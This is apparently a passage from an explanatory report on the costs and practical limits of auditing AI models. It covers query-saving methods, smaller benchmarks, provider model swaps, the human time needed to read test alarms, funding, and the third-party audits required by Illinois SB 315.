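| Toxicity detector with a planted bias | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Same | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| Same | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The headline 41-fold saving comes from the first row, which is the most favourable of the four. That saving is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the 5,956 runs from 1,268 to 7,652. For the commercial model, the saving was about fivefold with the strict target, but less than a third of the queries with the loose one.

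These savings are worth little money when the texts are short. With the text lengths assumed earlier, a call to GPT-6.2 Astra costs less than half a cent, so avoiding the 1,408 queries in the third row saves about $6. The method also has to retrain its stand-ins repeatedly on a graphics card, which Hartmann and colleagues admit conflicts with their aim of making audits affordable for groups with little money. Fewer queries still help when the provider limits them or when each one is a long agent task, though none of the work described here tried the method on agents.

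The auditor still needs a collection of texts labeled with the correct answer and the group each text concerns. Both experiments used about 50,000 texts. The range around the estimate isn't a firm guarantee when the stand-ins differ a lot from the audited model, as they did with GPT-4.1-mini. Because the program picks unusual texts, the auditor also can't simply reuse the model's answers to estimate a different score.

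### Smaller benchmarks

If the aim is only to rank models, most of a traditional benchmark is unnecessary. Hugging Face reports that researchers cut the computation for HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 and got nearly the same ranking. Another group reduced MMLU, a collection of 14,000 multiple-choice questions, to 100 questions with an error of about 2%. This works because a question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, doesn't help distinguish them.

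Agent benchmarks can be shortened much less. Keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved made them 2 to 3.5 times cheaper and preserved the ranking. The remaining tasks are still long, and their results still vary between attempts.

Such cuts are riskier for invariance testing. If a rewording changes a model's answer on 1% of questions, a random set of 100 questions has a 37% chance of including none of them. Dropping the tasks that nearly every agent solves is also risky when checking whether an update broke anything, because a new failure would be easiest to notice on those tasks. A subset chosen to preserve models' accuracy ranking may not preserve their invariance ranking, because invariance wasn't considered in choosing it.

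Hugging Face's preferred remedy is for testers to stop paying for the same runs. A company, a university, an auditor and a journalist may each run the same model on the same benchmark, and each usually publishes only a single score. If the first published every output, the others could apply their own pass marks and spend their money on new rewordings. But they would also inherit any mistakes in the original runs. Kapoor and colleagues discovered only after paying for an evaluation that one agent program they had tested included questions from the benchmark among its worked examples.

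### Access, updates and withdrawals

Outsiders normally can't read a commercial model's inner layers, whatever their budget, so they can't compute most of the variance matrices.

An outsider may not know which model produced an answer. Anthropic's safeguards redirect many biology and cybersecurity questions from Claude Fable 5.2 to less capable models, although customers using the developer interface have to set this up themselves. If a paraphrase triggers a safeguard that the original wording did not, the two answers come from different models. The product has then failed to treat the two wordings alike, which may matter to users, but the difference isn't evidence that Fable 5.2 itself would answer them differently.

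Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace one model with another under the same name without telling anyone. Resellers may also supply versions that store the model's numbers less precisely. If the switch happens between the original questions and the reworded ones, any resulting change in the answers will look like sensitivity to wording. Testers can send all versions of a question close together, and repeat a few fixed questions at the start and end of the test to see whether the answers have shifted. Neither precaution helps if the provider changes the interface. When OpenAI removed one setting from two of its models, several agent programs on the leaderboard stopped working until the researchers repaired them.

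Models may also be withdrawn or replaced after they are audited. Hartmann and colleagues published their audit of GPT-4.1-mini in January 2026, and OpenAI's price list already marks that model as deprecated, meaning it is being phased out. Anthropic told customers that Claude Fable 5 was unavailable, and later restored it. It has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and an audit of one version has to be repeated for the next.

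Time is also short. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers were getting far less time to study models before release. More machines help only up to a point. Kapoor and colleagues used hundreds of virtual machines to cut their runs from weeks to hours, but setting up a single benchmark had previously taken up to a week of someone's work.

### New transformations and new labels

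Rotation is useful only for pictures and a few other kinds of data. A tester who moves on to loan applications or recorded speech has to decide again which changes should not matter, write a program that makes them, and check that they do not change the correct answer. Isychev and colleagues' 32 rules were divided among seven models, an average of fewer than five per model.

Even for pictures, a family of transformations seldom changes just one thing. Rotating a picture also affects its corners, and a tester who brightens a photograph may adjust the contrast to compensate. Liao and colleagues advise anyone interested in these side effects to define a new family for them, which requires another set of test runs.

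Using a trained assessor adds more work, because each type of invariance needs its own assessor. *ML4ML* used 150 labelled networks for each type. If three specialists each spend five minutes on every network, labelling takes 37.5 person-hours for one type and 375 for ten. Someone must also train or collect the networks, and include enough bad ones for the assessor to learn from.

### The time it takes to read the alarms

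Zhou and colleagues call the cost and time of annotation and evaluation a major bottleneck in finding out how AI systems fail. Reading time can quickly come to cost more than the model calls. For example, a battery that applies 36 changes to each of 500 texts produces 18,000 changed texts. Running the originals and the changed texts once through each of 100 language models would take 1.85 million calls. At Astra's prices, and with the same short texts, these would cost about $8,100.

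The battery makes 1.8 million comparisons. If 18% of them raise an alarm, the rate that Cho and colleagues found with LLMorph, people have 324,000 alarms to read. At two minutes each, reading them takes 10,800 hours, or more than five years of full-time work for one person. At $50 an hour, that costs $540,000, 66 times as much as the calls.

Newer models should raise fewer alarms, but even at a rate of 1%, reading them would take 600 hours and cost $30,000. Having two people read each alarm to measure how often they agree would double the time. A battery this large would also raise some alarms by chance, and two minutes of reading won't always be enough to identify them.

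Sampling reduces the number of alarms a person has to read. Estimating one model's share of true alarms to within about five percentage points requires reading at most 385 randomly chosen alarms, which takes 13 hours, or about 1,300 hours for all 100 models. This is good enough to correct an overall failure rate, but a developer who wants a reliable list of faults to repair still needs a person, or a language model with its own errors, to check the remaining alarms.

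### Who can bear the cost

Anyone with a graphics card can check small image classifiers. A university group can probably afford a single check of a commercial language model on short texts, which costs up to a few thousand dollars if the model doesn't reason at length. Agents are too expensive for outsiders to test. According to Hugging Face, academic groups, government AI safety institutes and journalists now run out of money before they reach technical limits. Comparing six models on PaperBench with three attempts each would cost more than $150,000.

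Testing is a small expense for the companies that build the models. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million, so even the $320,000 version of the leaderboard would add less than 1%. It warns that if only these companies can afford reliable results, AI systems will end up being evaluated inside the laboratories that make them.

Grants can cover part of the cost. Kapoor and colleagues had money from Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and Princeton, but OpenAI also gave them credits to test its own models. Nothing suggests that the credits affected the results, but they made an outside evaluation depend in part on the goodwill of a company whose models were being tested.

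### Illinois's audit requirement

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers of frontier models to have an independent third party audit them every year. The governor signed it on July 6, 2026, and the requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the threshold as revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits, and that the Illinois law has detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the auditor must follow accepted auditing standards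 and have no financial interest in the outcome, and the public must get a summary within 30 days.

The law requires developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require a fixed set of tests. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. An auditor could therefore pass a developer without running an invariance check if the developer didn't promise one in its framework. Two developers with different frameworks could also pass after quite different tests, and their models would be hard to compare from the two summaries.

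Developers have to hire the auditors themselves, so the expense falls on companies that can afford it. For a developer just above the threshold, eight attempts at every task on the whole agent leaderboard would cost less than 0.1% of a year's revenue. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) adds that large developers will pay assessments towards the cost of administering the law.
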